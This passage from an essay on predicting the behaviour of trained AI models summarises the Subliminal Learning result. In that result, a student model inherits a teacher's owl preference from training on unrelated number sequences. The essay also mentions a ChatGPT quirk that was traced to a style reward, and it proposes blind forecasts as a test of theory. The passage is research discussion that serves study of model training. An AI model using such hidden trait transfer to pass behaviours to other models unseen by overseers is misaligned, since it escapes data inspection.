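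Some results already have this form. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), a language model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of the original model, without that preference, was trained on them. The copy also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The paper proves that if two networks start from the same parameters, a small enough training step in which one imitates the other tends to move its behaviour towards the other's, whatever the inputs. Consistent with this, the effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different parameters. A developer who knew the theorem would have a reason to test for inherited traits that inspecting the training data would not reveal.

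However, the theorem doesn't predict which traits will pass from one model to another after a long period of training, or how strongly. Most particular behaviours are still explained only after they appear. For example, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" style only after users had complained about them. The generalisation bounds do make predictions in advance, but only about average loss. Large networks may depend on so many details of their data and training that no theory much simpler than the training run itself could predict their behaviour.

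A blind forecast would be a fair test of a theory of validation. Researchers would receive a model's training data, its rewards and a description of the training method. Before anyone trained the model, they would publish predictions for a long list of specific behaviours, including some in situations that no earlier test had covered. A successful theory would have to predict changes such as the spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy setting, and do so more accurately than one could by assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It would also have to identify behaviours that an update would not change, because the company could keep its old evidence about those.
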